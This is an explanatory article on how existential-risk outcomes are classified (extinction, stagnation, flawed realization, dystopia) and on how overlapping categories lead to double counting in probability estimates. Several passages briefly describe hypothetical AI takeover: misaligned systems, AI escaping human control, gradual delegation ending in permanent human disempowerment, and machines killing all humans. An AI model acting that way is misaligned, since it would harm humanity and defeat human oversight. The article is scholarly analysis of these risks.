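# How existential-risk outcomes are classified, and whether the categories double count

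## What is being classified, and what double counting means

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes humanity's premature extinction or the permanent loss of most of its potential. An existential risk is the possibility of such an event, or its probability. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and risk analysts have sorted these catastrophes into classes, such as extinction, permanent stagnation or permanent tyranny, and some have put a probability on each class. Adding these probabilities double counts any possible future that belongs to two classes, and some authors never meant their classes to be mutually exclusive.

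### Existential catastrophe, extinction and global catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." His 2013 revision defines it as a risk that threatens such life with premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable future development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential."

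Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, quotes both definitions and treats them as essentially equivalent. Ord's leaves out extinction because mentioning it would be redundant, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. In a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* reproduces, he also explains that his use of "humanity" does not exclude the value of other animals, the environment or whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, prefer a definition based on expected value, but they still use "existential catastrophe" for the event and "existential risk" for the chance of it.

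Existential catastrophe and extinction come apart in both directions. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, Greaves notes, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and an extinction that came as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on a decision. Hence "premature." In the other direction, she lists futures in which people survive and most of the value does not:

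- A nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns.
- A totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world, and most later people live badly under it.
- Extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

Extinction in the relevant sense is therefore one kind of existential catastrophe. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* lists it alongside irrecoverable collapse and some "more esoteric dystopian scenarios." Adding a figure for extinction to a figure for existential catastrophe would count extinction twice.

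Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the wider class. They argue that defining existential risk by lost value instead of by extinction builds in utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions, and that most people do not hold these values. Longtermism is, roughly, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. The objection also matters for classification, because analysts who agree on every fact about a future society are much more likely to disagree about whether it has lost most of its potential than about whether anyone is alive.

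A global catastrophe from which humanity recovers is not existential. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserves "existential" for those that are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be endurable, meaning that humanity could eventually recover, however bad it was to live through.

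Not every existential catastrophe would be a global catastrophe either. The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* takes its loose threshold for a global catastrophe from a 2008 book by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Under that definition, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss would qualify, 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not, and the range in between is left vague. Many existential catastrophes would easily meet this threshold. But a world could settle peacefully and permanently into a deeply flawed ideology that most of its people like, with no spike in deaths and no economic damage. That catastrophe would be existential but not global, so the two classes overlap and neither contains the other.

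Existential outcomes differ from merely terrible ones in being permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on AI systems escaping human control, uses the same criterion to separate "strict" loss of control, which nothing could ever reverse, from lesser forms. But permanence is hard to observe. Greaves points out that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it would last. Classifying by outcome therefore means classifying whole futures in hindsight, and an analyst today can only assign probabilities to them.

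### Causes, pathways and outcomes

Lists of existential risks tend to mix causes, such as nuclear war, with outcomes, such as extinction. They also include pathways, the steps by which a cause might lead to an outcome, such as the gradual delegation of decisions to machines. In *The precipice*, Ord classifies only outcomes, however they come about, by which features of the future get locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

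Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate causes, pathways and outcomes more carefully than most. Their causes include misaligned autonomous systems (systems pursuing objectives their designers did not intend), harmful use by people, failures inside organizations, and competition that pushes unsafe systems into use. Their outcomes are human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment, in which people have lost meaningful influence over civilization's course and any realistic way of regaining it. The pathways connect the causes to the outcomes. In the gradual delegation pathway, people hand authority over consequential decisions to AI systems, gradually lose their own influence, and then lose the realistic means of restoring it, which makes the loss permanent.

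Each step in a chain from global disruption to the collapse of civilization to extinction needs its own argument, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. Similarly, "nuclear war" on a list of existential risks has to mean only the futures in which a nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe. Bostrom excludes an exchange between India and Pakistan, for instance, arguing that it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential.

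A single future can fall under all three kinds of heading. Suppose governments hand more and more of their military command to automated systems until no official can in practice overrule them. A false alarm then sets off a nuclear war, and the survivors die out in the cold years afterward. This future belongs under nuclear war in a list of causes, under gradual delegation in a list of pathways, and under extinction in a list of outcomes. A list that included all three entries would contain the same future three times.

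Classifying strictly by cause does not remove the difficulty, because one catastrophe can have several causes. The essay *Existential Risk is a single category* describes a hypothetical case in which nuclear weapons cause a partial collapse of civilization, and an extremist group then ends the world with an engineered virus. This catastrophe could be classified under nuclear weapons or bioterrorism, and the definition of existential risk doesn't settle which, because it defines existential catastrophes only by their outcomes.

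### Overlap and the two-event rule

Classes are *mutually exclusive* when no future can belong to two of them. They are *exhaustive* when every future of the relevant kind belongs to at least one. A set of classes with both properties is a *partition*, so the probabilities of its classes add up to the total probability of those futures.

Exhaustiveness is easier to achieve than exclusivity, because an author can add a residual class. Bostrom does this by including "Something unforeseen" in each of his lists. Sienicki and Sienicki say that their three outcomes may overlap. An extinct species has no civilization and no influence over anything, so an extinction can satisfy all three descriptions. An analyst could place each future in only one category by applying the headings in order: extinction first, then irreversible collapse with survivors, then disempowerment of survivors whose civilization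 still stands.

Where classes do overlap, the probability that at least one of two events happens follows a simple rule:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The "or" includes the case in which both happen. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 4 of them, nuclear war helps to bring about an existential catastrophe (event A), and in 5 of them, delegating authority to machines does (event B). Two futures are in both groups, because they run like the false-alarm story above. Adding 4 and 5 gives 9, which counts those two futures twice. The correct total is 7: two with nuclear war alone, three with delegation alone, and two with both. The rule gives the same total, since 0.04 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.07. The separate figures for A and B don't determine this total, because the overlap could be anything from 0 to 4 futures, which would make the total anything from 9 down to 5.

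The same error makes estimates of success too low when failure modes overlap. Bostrom describes a "direct" way of estimating humanity's chances, which is to assign each failure mode a probability, add the probabilities, and subtract the sum from one. With these invented numbers, and assuming no other dangers, that gives a 91 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, when the true figure is 93 percent. The method is sound only if the failure modes exclude one another.

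*Conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another occurs. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). In the example, delegation plays a part in 2 of the 4 nuclear catastrophes, so P(B | A) is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the size of an overlap, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Sienicki and Sienicki use this to build a true partition out of their overlapping outcomes. Let E be the event that at least one of the three occurs, and let C be an AI-mediated catastrophe on the scale of a civilization. Every future either contains C or does not, so:

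P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

The numbers here are illustrative, since their paper gives none. If C has a probability of 10 percent, and 20 percent of such catastrophes end in an existential outcome, the first term is 2 percent. If existential outcomes without any such catastrophe have a probability of 1 percent, the total is 3 percent. An analyst who looked only at disasters would miss that last 1 percent, which includes slow disempowerment. The calculation doesn't assume that C and E are independent. The 20 percent is a share of only the futures that contain C, so adding it to a probability for all futures would make no sense.

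### Three complaints that go by one name

Critics who say that a list of existential risks "double counts" can mean three different things. The simplest is that someone has counted the same future twice in a total, which is how 7 percent became 9 above. This happens when classes overlap and someone adds their probabilities without subtracting the overlap. It is the only one of the three complaints that is about directly inflating a probability.

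Often the complaint is only that the same future appears under two headings. A book might tell the false-alarm story in its chapter on nuclear weapons and again in its chapter on AI. Readers may think these are two separate dangers, but the repetition doesn't raise any probability, because nobody has added the two together. Sienicki and Sienicki's outcomes overlap without inflating their total, because they define the total as the probability that at least one outcome occurs. An extinction therefore counts once, however many of the descriptions it fits. The same label can also refer to different futures. Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence under two of his classes, but in one it annihilates humankind, and in the other it takes over and pursues its faulty goals, producing a highly advanced future with only a small part of the good that was possible.

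The remaining complaint is that someone has counted the same loss of value twice within one history. Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case shows how this could happen. A dictatorship takes over the world with the help of AI that makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows it is permanent, and everyone else keeps hoping for a successful revolt. If the public later finds out, the discovery counts as a catastrophe as well as the takeover, on a definition that calls an event an existential catastrophe whenever learning of it would drastically lower the expected value of the future. Greaves is inclined to think that the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery was only evidence of it.

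Suppose this history has a probability of 1 percent and destroys 90 percent of the future's value. The expected loss is then 0.9 percent of that value. An analyst who counted the full loss once for the takeover and again for the discovery would get 1.8 percent, although the dictatorship destroyed the 90 percent only once. The analyst's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe would still be 1 percent. It would rise to 2 percent only if the analyst also repeated the plain arithmetical error of adding the probabilities of the two events as though they belonged to separate histories.

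## Bostrom's two classifications

Bostrom has classified existential catastrophes by outcome twice, in 2002 and in 2013. His 2002 classes overlap, partly because he defines one by how fast the disaster happens and the others by what kind of civilization results. The 2013 classes come much closer to a partition, but whether they form one depends on a few questions he leaves open, such as how long a species must last before it counts as having stagnated rather than died out.

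### The 2002 scheme

Bostrom took the names of his four classes (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" and partly from the title of a book on relativity by the philosopher John Earman. He defines crunches, shrieks and whimpers in terms of *posthumanity*, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater physical and intellectual capacities than people have now.

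In a *bang*, intelligent life originating on Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, which may be accidental or deliberate. Bostrom ordered his examples roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is first, with someone releasing self-replicating machines the size of bacteria that eat or poison the biosphere. He thought such machines would be much easier to build than a defense against them. Nuclear war is next, followed by the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity may unknowingly be living, badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered virus. Natural disease, asteroid impacts and runaway global warming are at the bottom.

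In a *crunch*, human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity. Survivors of a collapse might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the world, stop technological progress, and use surveillance or mind control to make its government permanent. Bostrom also considers natural selection for fertility over intelligence, but he thinks this process is so slow that other developments would overtake it. He uses "technological arrest" for the possibility that the technology needed for posthumanity is too difficult to develop.

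In a *shriek*, humanity attains some form of posthumanity, but only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable." Bostrom imagines an *upload*, a human mind running on a computer, that keeps finding ways to make itself smarter and soon has enough power to stop anyone else from uploading. The world then reflects one mind's selfish preferences. A repressive world government or a superintelligence with faulty goals could have a similar effect.

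In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses all or nearly all of what people value. This could happen through evolutionary competition, in which beings that forgo unproductive pleasures crowd out those that pursue them. It could also happen through conquest by hostile aliens, which Bostrom counts as a whimper because a civilization spread across galaxies would take a long time to destroy.

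The word "sudden" leaves a gap in this scheme. If humanity dwindled to extinction over ten thousand years without ever becoming posthuman, that would be too slow to count as a bang, and it would not be a crunch because a crunch requires human life to continue. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of fertility only among the hazards he left off his list of bangs as too unlikely, though his definition would have excluded it anyway.

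There are overlaps too. A stone-age remnant of humanity that survives for 50,000 years and then dies in an asteroid impact fits both crunch and bang. A posthuman world that one upload controls, and that a physics experiment then destroys in an instant, fits both shriek and bang. Bostrom himself was unsure about a superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back forever. He thought it could count as a crunch only if the machine were too limited to be a form of posthumanity itself, since otherwise the outcome would be a shriek. (His endnote has "whimper" where the context calls for "crunch," apparently by mistake.)

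### The 2013 scheme

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) came in between and sorted futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. These cover good futures as well as bad ones, since posthumanity might go well. Four years later, his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* built its classes around *technological maturity* instead of posthumanity. A technologically mature civilization has economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. It could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. It doesn't need to have done any of this, as long as it could do so easily and quickly.

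*Human extinction* means that humanity goes extinct before reaching technological maturity. Bostrom counts every such extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if it would be fairly benign under some theories of value.

*Permanent stagnation* means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. It has three subclasses:

- *Unrecovered collapse*: civilization loses much of its technology and productive capacity and never regains it. A critical resource might be gone for good, or someone might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down any civilization, and nobody could suppress the knowledge.
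- *Plateauing*: progress levels off far below maturity, perhaps under a regime that surveillance and chemical manipulation of the brain make impossible to overthrow.
- *Recurrent collapse*: civilization repeatedly falls and recovers without ever getting to maturity.

Bostrom doubts that a plateau or a cycle of collapses could go on indefinitely. The more cycles there are, the more likely it is that one ends differently, either with civilization advancing toward maturity or with a collapse from which it never recovers. He also notes that if many cycles were normal, and populations were similar in each, it would be odd for people today to find themselves in the first.

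In a *flawed realization*, humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that Bostrom calls "dismally and irremediably flawed." "Dismally" means that the future realizes only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly correct the flaw later. In one subclass, *unconsummated realization*, humanity never puts its mature technology to good use. Machines might replace biological minds but have no conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy the civilization's wealth. Or vast numbers of conscious minds might exist but be much less happy than they could have been.

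The other subclass is *ephemeral realization*, in which humanity uses its technology well at first but has reached maturity in a way that ensures the good state will degenerate. For example, humanity might reach maturity divided into factions, having missed its last chance to form a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the highest level. War, competition among machine minds or a race to colonize space might then waste an otherwise good future.

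In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them. Bostrom includes this class for completeness. He thinks people today can do nothing about it beyond securing a good start. He also thinks it may be very unlikely, because a disaster on one planet could not kill a species with many self-sustaining colonies, fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and a mature civilization would have superintelligent advice. The main danger might be hostile aliens, or whoever is running the simulation if humanity lives in one.

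### What changed

The 2013 scheme has no condition about speed, so it covers slow extinction. It also depends on what a civilization can do, whereas the 2002 scheme depended on what its members had become. If people were able to enhance themselves but freely decided not to, it's hard to say whether their development into posthumanity had been "thwarted" in the 2002 sense. In the 2013 scheme they are technologically mature, and their future is a catastrophe only if it goes badly in some other way.

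Whimpers no longer exist as a class. Bostrom moved evolutionary competition and wasteful colonization races to ephemeral realization, and hostile aliens to subsequent ruination. Applying both sets of definitions to the same futures gives:

| Future | 2002 class | 2013 class |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills everyone this century | Bang | Human extinction |
| Fertility slowly falls until the species dies out, long before maturity | None | Human extinction |
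| A stable world government permanently halts technology | Crunch | Permanent stagnation |
| One upload runs a posthuman world to suit itself | Shriek | Flawed realization |
| Competition among machine minds gradually squeezes out everything valuable | Whimper | Flawed realization |
| Hostile aliens destroy a thriving galactic civilization | Whimper | Subsequent ruination |

### The 2013 scheme as a series of questions

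An analyst can sort futures into the 2013 classes by asking yes-or-no questions:

1. Does humanity ever reach technological maturity?
2. If it doesn't, does it die out early? If yes, the future is a human extinction. If no, it is a permanent stagnation.
3. If it does reach maturity, was the start dismally and irremediably flawed? If yes, the future is a flawed realization.
4. If the start was sound, did later events permanently ruin humanity's prospects? If yes, the future is a subsequent ruination. If no, there was no existential catastrophe.

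Questions arranged like this always produce a partition, provided that each has exactly one answer for every future it applies to. Each future then follows a single path through the questions and ends up in exactly one class.

Imagine again 100 equally likely futures, with invented numbers. Humanity goes extinct early in 12, stagnates in 8, and reaches maturity in the other 80. In 20 of those 80, maturity is irremediably flawed from the start, and later events ruin 3 of the remaining 60. The total is 12 + 8 + 20 + 3 = 43 catastrophes, which leaves 57 successes. The probability of ruination is 5 percent given a good start to maturity, but ruination adds 3 percentage points to the total risk. Bostrom's judgment is also about the conditional probability, which he calls perhaps extremely low "conditional on getting the setup right."

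It is usually clear enough whether humanity reaches maturity, although "close to" the feasible maximum is vague. Dictatorships are harder to classify. If a world government bans advanced technology and humanity has lost the ability to develop it quickly, the future is a stagnation. If the same government could develop the technology whenever it liked but refuses, humanity is mature and the future is probably a flawed realization. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem and never uses its great technological capabilities. He classifies this as a flawed realization, even though it looks like a collapse.

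### Stagnation that ends in extinction

Every civilization that fails to reach maturity eventually dies out, so the question about dying out, taken literally, has the same answer for all of them. Bostrom says in an endnote that the cycles of recurrent collapse eventually end in human extinction. In another, he says that permanent stagnation might prevent humanity from surviving once the brightening Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. He defines human extinction as going extinct before reaching maturity, so on a literal reading every permanent stagnation is also a human extinction.

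"Survives" has to mean something like "survives for a long time," but Bostrom doesn't say how long. Suppose a nuclear war leaves 10,000 people who cannot rebuild, and the last of their descendants dies 300 years later. With a cutoff of 1,000 years, this counts as extinction. If an analyst instead asks whether humanity lost its chance of maturity before it died out, it counts as an unrecovered collapse.

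The cutoff is arbitrary, but it works better than a rule based on when recovery stops being realistic. The chance of recovery might fade gradually, without disappearing at any particular moment. And almost any extinction that takes more than an instant includes a period when some people are still alive but recovery is no longer realistic, so that rule would classify most extinctions as stagnations.

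The choice of rule doesn't affect the total probability of existential catastrophe. In the example with 100 futures, moving the cutoff might change 12 extinctions and 8 stagnations into 14 and 6, but 20 futures would still fail to reach maturity. The total is wrong only if someone estimates the two classes separately, with a different rule for each, and adds the results.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objects that "permanent" is too strong a condition, because it excludes a stagnation that severely cripples civilization for millions or even billions of years but ends in recovery. In the series of questions, such a future counts as reaching maturity, so it has to be judged by how that maturity begins. Bostrom would probably accept this result for the shorter delays, since he calls a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the length of the future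 that might follow.

The three subclasses of stagnation can also overlap when a civilization's condition changes over time. If civilization collapses and recovers ten times, then collapses an eleventh time and never recovers, its history fits both recurrent collapse and unrecovered collapse. An analyst who wanted separate probabilities for the subclasses would need a further rule, such as classifying each history by the condition it spends the most time in.

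Bostrom's class of human extinction is also narrower than its name. He points out that it excludes cases where humanity reaches maturity and then goes extinct. Humanity might die out within any of his four classes, because a flawed or ruined civilization can also go extinct. An estimate of the chance that humanity dies out by some date is therefore not an estimate of the human extinction class, and adding it to an estimate of flawed realization could count some futures twice.

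### Doomed or unlucky

Ephemeral realization and subsequent ruination can involve the same sequence of events, in which a mature civilization flourishes for a while and then decays permanently. Bostrom distinguishes them by whether the decay was already unavoidable when the civilization reached maturity. If humanity reaches maturity with rival factions that are bound to wreck the future, that is an ephemeral realization, even if the decisive war comes a million years later. If aliens destroy a civilization that would otherwise have lasted, that is a subsequent ruination.

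To tell a doomed future from an unlucky one, an analyst has to compare it with others that begin in the same way. If humanity reaches maturity in exactly the same condition in 100 futures and all 100 go on to decay, the condition was doomed. If only 2 decay, those 2 were unlucky. If 60 decay, the answer is much less clear. "Doomed" suggests near certainty, but Bostrom's definition of "irremediably" requires only that nobody could *feasibly* put things right, which is weaker than saying that nobody possibly could. Someone has to choose the share of futures that must decay, such as 95 percent, for the condition to count as doomed.

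A threshold can misclassify futures that turn out well. Suppose 97 of the 100 futures decay and 3 pull through. The start was irremediably flawed by the 95 percent standard, so all 100 would count as flawed realizations, including the 3 in which the good state lasted. Greaves discusses a related case, a world dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown, and thinks that small chance shouldn't stop the takeover from counting as an existential catastrophe. That makes sense for judging the takeover when it happens. For sorting whole futures by how they end up, it is simpler to check first whether the value was lost and, if it was, whether the start made the loss nearly unavoidable. This gives 97 catastrophes instead of 100.

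Bostrom also warns against judging a civilization's start by how much value it produces early. A civilization might save its energy until the universe is older and colder, when the same energy would allow more computation. It could look barren for a very long time and still be on course to realize most of its potential.

The placement of the threshold affects Bostrom's argument that subsequent ruination is unlikely. If a civilization that reaches maturity with a high chance of decay counts as a flawed realization, the remaining civilizations have good prospects by definition. The low probability of ruination therefore comes partly from the definition, and to that extent it isn't evidence that mature civilizations are safe. Bostrom explicitly reasons this way in one case, saying that if reaching maturity without a singleton would condemn a civilization to decay, then any civilization that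 avoids flawed realization must be able to solve global coordination problems.

### Machines that replace everyone

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He defines humanity this broadly because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what people have reason to value. People could evolve or alter themselves until they no longer belonged to *Homo sapiens* without this being a catastrophe. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center that Bostrom directed, adds in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that replacing humans with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, although it might be if the machines' quality of life were far worse.

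Suppose that AI systems kill every human being and then build an advanced civilization of their own. The systems are intelligent and come from Earth, so they count as "humanity" in Bostrom's sense. He also says that a superintelligent-machine civilization able to develop the relevant technologies rapidly would count as mature. "Humanity" has therefore reached technological maturity, and the death of every human being does not count as human extinction in his classification. The future is an unconsummated realization if the machines have no conscious experience, but it isn't an existential catastrophe if they are conscious and flourish.

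In his 2002 paper, Bostrom doesn't apply his definition of a bang consistently. He lists a badly programmed superintelligence as a bang, giving the example of a machine that converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device. The people are dead, but intelligence originating on Earth survives, so the case fits the definition only if the machine doesn't count as "life."

Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction. In Torres's example, someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist. The upload makes many copies of itself, which become superintelligent, destroy humanity, colonize the cosmos and live happily. By Bostrom's definition, this is not an existential catastrophe. Defining extinction as the end of *Homo sapiens* causes the opposite problem, the Problem of Good Extinction. If natural selection turned people into a wiser and more altruistic species over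 millions of years, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but few would call it a disaster. Torres tentatively suggests defining the relevant group as the current population, or any future population that people care about. This gives the intuitive answer in both examples, but it makes extinction itself depend on what people value.

Other definitions lead to different classes. Greaves adds the word "sentient," so that extinction means the premature end of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. Sienicki and Sienicki use "AI extinction risk" only for the biological extinction of humans. If machines kill everyone and build a mature civilization, the three definitions give these results:

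| Who has to survive | The machines are conscious and flourish | The machines have no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | No existential catastrophe | Flawed realization |
| Intelligent, sentient life from Earth (Greaves) | No existential catastrophe | Human extinction |
| Biological humans (Sienicki and Sienicki) | Human extinction | Human extinction |

Greaves allows one exception, in which humanity goes extinct but machines without experience go on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives go very well. She thinks this need not be an existential catastrophe.

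Each of these definitions can give a partition if used consistently, but mixing them causes double counting. Suppose an analyst takes a probability of extinction from someone who defines it as the extinction of biological humans, and adds a probability of flawed realization from someone who defines extinction as that of Earth-originating intelligent life. Futures with unconscious machines would then be counted in both figures.

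Some philosophers have tried to settle who counts by asking what human beings are. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli compares two theories. According to *animalism*, each of us is a biological organism, so a nonbiological machine can never be one of us, and a machine takeover that kills all humans would be our extinction. According to the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind or self. A machine with the right kind of consciousness and mental continuity might be one of us, though Sauchelli doubts that such a mind can exist without a biological brain.

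Sauchelli argues that if people survived an environmental disaster by replacing everything but their brains or nervous systems with artificial parts, an animalist would have to call this extinction. Many people who worry about existential risk would probably disagree.

Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, bases her definition of humanity on what people value about humans. According to Sauchelli, she defines it as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, because it may matter to people that human bodies are the ones that continue. Sauchelli replies that this bodily kinship needs some justification before it can guide policy.

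Bostrom's wording may also be too broad in another way. Convergence Analysis points out that if humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, it would also be Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom considers this possibility and still treats the loss of humans as an extinction, partly because the new species might lack the qualities people value. Convergence Analysis prefers the phrase "humanity or its descendants," which excludes the unrelated species and can still include machines, if machines count as descendants.

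### Different values, different classes

Bostrom observes that the criteria for human extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive, whereas those for flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative. Facts about a civilization's capabilities are enough to determine whether it reached maturity, but judging whether that maturity was dismally flawed from the start also requires a view about what makes a future good.

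People with different values will therefore put the same future in different classes. Consider a mature civilization of digital minds that are extremely happy but have no art, friendship or curiosity. Someone who thinks only happiness matters would call it a success, while someone who thinks the missing things are essential would call it a flawed realization. Bostrom gives the example that if helping wild animals matters enough, reaching maturity without ever helping them could count as a flawed realization.

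Bostrom had already acknowledged this problem in 2002, when he wrote that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. If a good posthuman world must include as many as possible of the people alive today, even a smooth transition to posthumanity 80 years from now would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would have died, unless medicine could extend their lives or preserve them. Bostrom leaves open whether to accept that assumption.

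With stagnation, people can agree on how to classify an outcome and still disagree about whether it is bad. Torres mentions anarcho-primitivists, who might say that humanity would reach its full potential by returning to hunting and gathering. If everyone permanently did so, the future would be a permanent stagnation by Bostrom's criteria, whatever the primitivists thought of it. Bostrom accepts this possibility, since he says that an existential catastrophe is not by definition bad all things considered.

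Greaves argues that, depending on how existential catastrophe is defined, people with different values will disagree either about which events qualify or about how bad the qualifying events are. She doesn't think either kind of definition is clearly better for discussion. The 2013 scheme combines the two, because people can agree on the facts of a stagnation and still dispute how bad it is, whereas a dispute about a flawed realization is a dispute about whether it belongs in the class.

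Each person can still put every outcome in exactly one category, but combining different people's estimates can count an outcome twice. Suppose the happy digital civilization has a probability of 10 percent. If an analyst takes the probability of flawed realization from someone who condemns that civilization and the probability of success from someone who approves of it, both figures will include that 10 percent, and the probabilities of all the outcomes may add up to 110 percent.

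Someone who is unsure about the values can divide the probability instead. If she thinks there is an even chance that such a civilization would be dismally flawed, she can assign 5 percent to flawed realization and 5 percent to success. Bostrom thinks people should take this kind of moral uncertainty into account, but he considers the exact method an open question.

### Torres's criticism of the grid

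Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 book expanded the 2002 grid that separates existential risks from lesser ones, and Bostrom expanded it again in 2013. The 2013 grid has five levels of scope: personal, local, global, trans-generational (affecting humanity for many generations) and pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). Its three levels of severity are imperceptible, endurable and crushing. Existential risks are pan-generational and at least crushing.

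Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, objects mainly to the 2008 version, which used "terminal" instead of "crushing" and had transgenerational as its highest level of scope. Torres argues that "imperceptible" is only a subcategory of "endurable," because people can endure a harm they barely notice. That is true of the words' ordinary meanings, but Bostrom's 2013 definitions make the two levels mutually exclusive, because an endurable harm must be significant, though not enough to completely ruin quality of life, and an imperceptible harm is barely noticeable.

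Torres's complaint about scope is stronger. Personal, local and global describe how widely a harm spreads at one time, whereas transgenerational describes how long it lasts. The grid has no place for a harm that affects few people at once but lasts for generations, such as a survivable mutation in one person's reproductive cells that may pass to all of that person's descendants. Torres would fix this by splitting scope into separate measures of space and time.

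The word "terminal" is also confusing, because Bostrom and Ćirković define it to include permanent and drastic reductions in quality of life as well as death, so people can survive some terminal events. Torres would reserve the word for events that nobody in the affected group survives. Bostrom had already removed most of the confusion in 2013 by replacing "terminal" with "crushing."

None of these objections makes Bostrom's four classes overlap. The grid determines which risks are existential, and the classes then divide those by maturity, survival and value. An analyst could replace the grid with Torres's version, which still counts some survivable disasters as existential, and sort the remaining futures as before. Torres's examples of good and bad extinction matter more for the classes because they concern the meaning of "humanity," and until someone settles that meaning, there is no definite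 answer to whether humanity reaches maturity.

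## Later classifications by outcome, pathway and vulnerability

Ord's three outcome classes cover much the same futures as Bostrom's four but divide them differently, so it isn't safe to combine figures from the two schemes. Sienicki and Sienicki use three overlapping outcomes and avoid double counting by asking only whether a future reaches at least one of them. Other authors classify causes, social weaknesses or amounts of suffering, and their categories don't add up to a total risk.

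### Ord's three outcomes

Ord calls a world without humans *extinction*, a world without civilization *unrecoverable collapse*, and a world whose civilization is intact but has little or no value *unrecoverable dystopia*. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he illustrates collapse with a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. His example of a dystopia is "a world in chains," in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and enslaves people.

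He divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them:

- In an *undesired dystopia*, nobody wants the system, but nobody can change it alone. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a society where everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, and they all obey it because the others would kill them if they didn't.
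- In an *enforced dystopia*, a small group imposes the system on everyone else, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- In a *desired dystopia*, most people want the world they have. They might never recognize some serious injustice, or they might all be committed to a single fundamentalist religion. They might also deliberately replace themselves with machines that can't feel anything, without realizing how much would be lost.

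These subclasses can overlap over time. A dictatorship might take power by force and then raise later generations to love it, so it would be an enforced dystopia in its first century and a desired one after that.

Ord counts a loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe even if a little flourishing or a remote chance of recovery remains, and he deliberately leaves the thresholds vague, according to passages quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. Convergence Analysis would prefer his definition to specify "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, and would call smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes." A permanent loss of a third of humanity's potential would therefore fall outside all three classes.

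Ord also says that merely locking in the present state of civilization would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds it. Humanity might do this by irrevocably giving up technological progress. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may have terrible long-term results. Since people and civilization both survive, this future has to count as a dystopia in his scheme, even if most people would find it pleasant.

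### Ord's classes and Bostrom's

Unlike Ord's classes, Bostrom's 2013 classes depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity. Extinction before maturity counts as extinction in both schemes. If a mature civilization destroys itself in a war, that is still extinction in Ord's scheme. In Bostrom's, it is flawed realization if the war was already unavoidable when the civilization matured, and subsequent ruination otherwise.

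Unrecoverable collapse usually corresponds to permanent stagnation. The exception is when a mature civilization falls and leaves only foragers. Bostrom would again classify that case by whether the civilization's start was sound.

Dystopias fall into more of the categories. A society that gives up technology for good counts as permanent stagnation, but a tyranny with mature technology is probably a flawed realization. A permanent tyranny that takes over a mature civilization after a good start counts as subsequent ruination.

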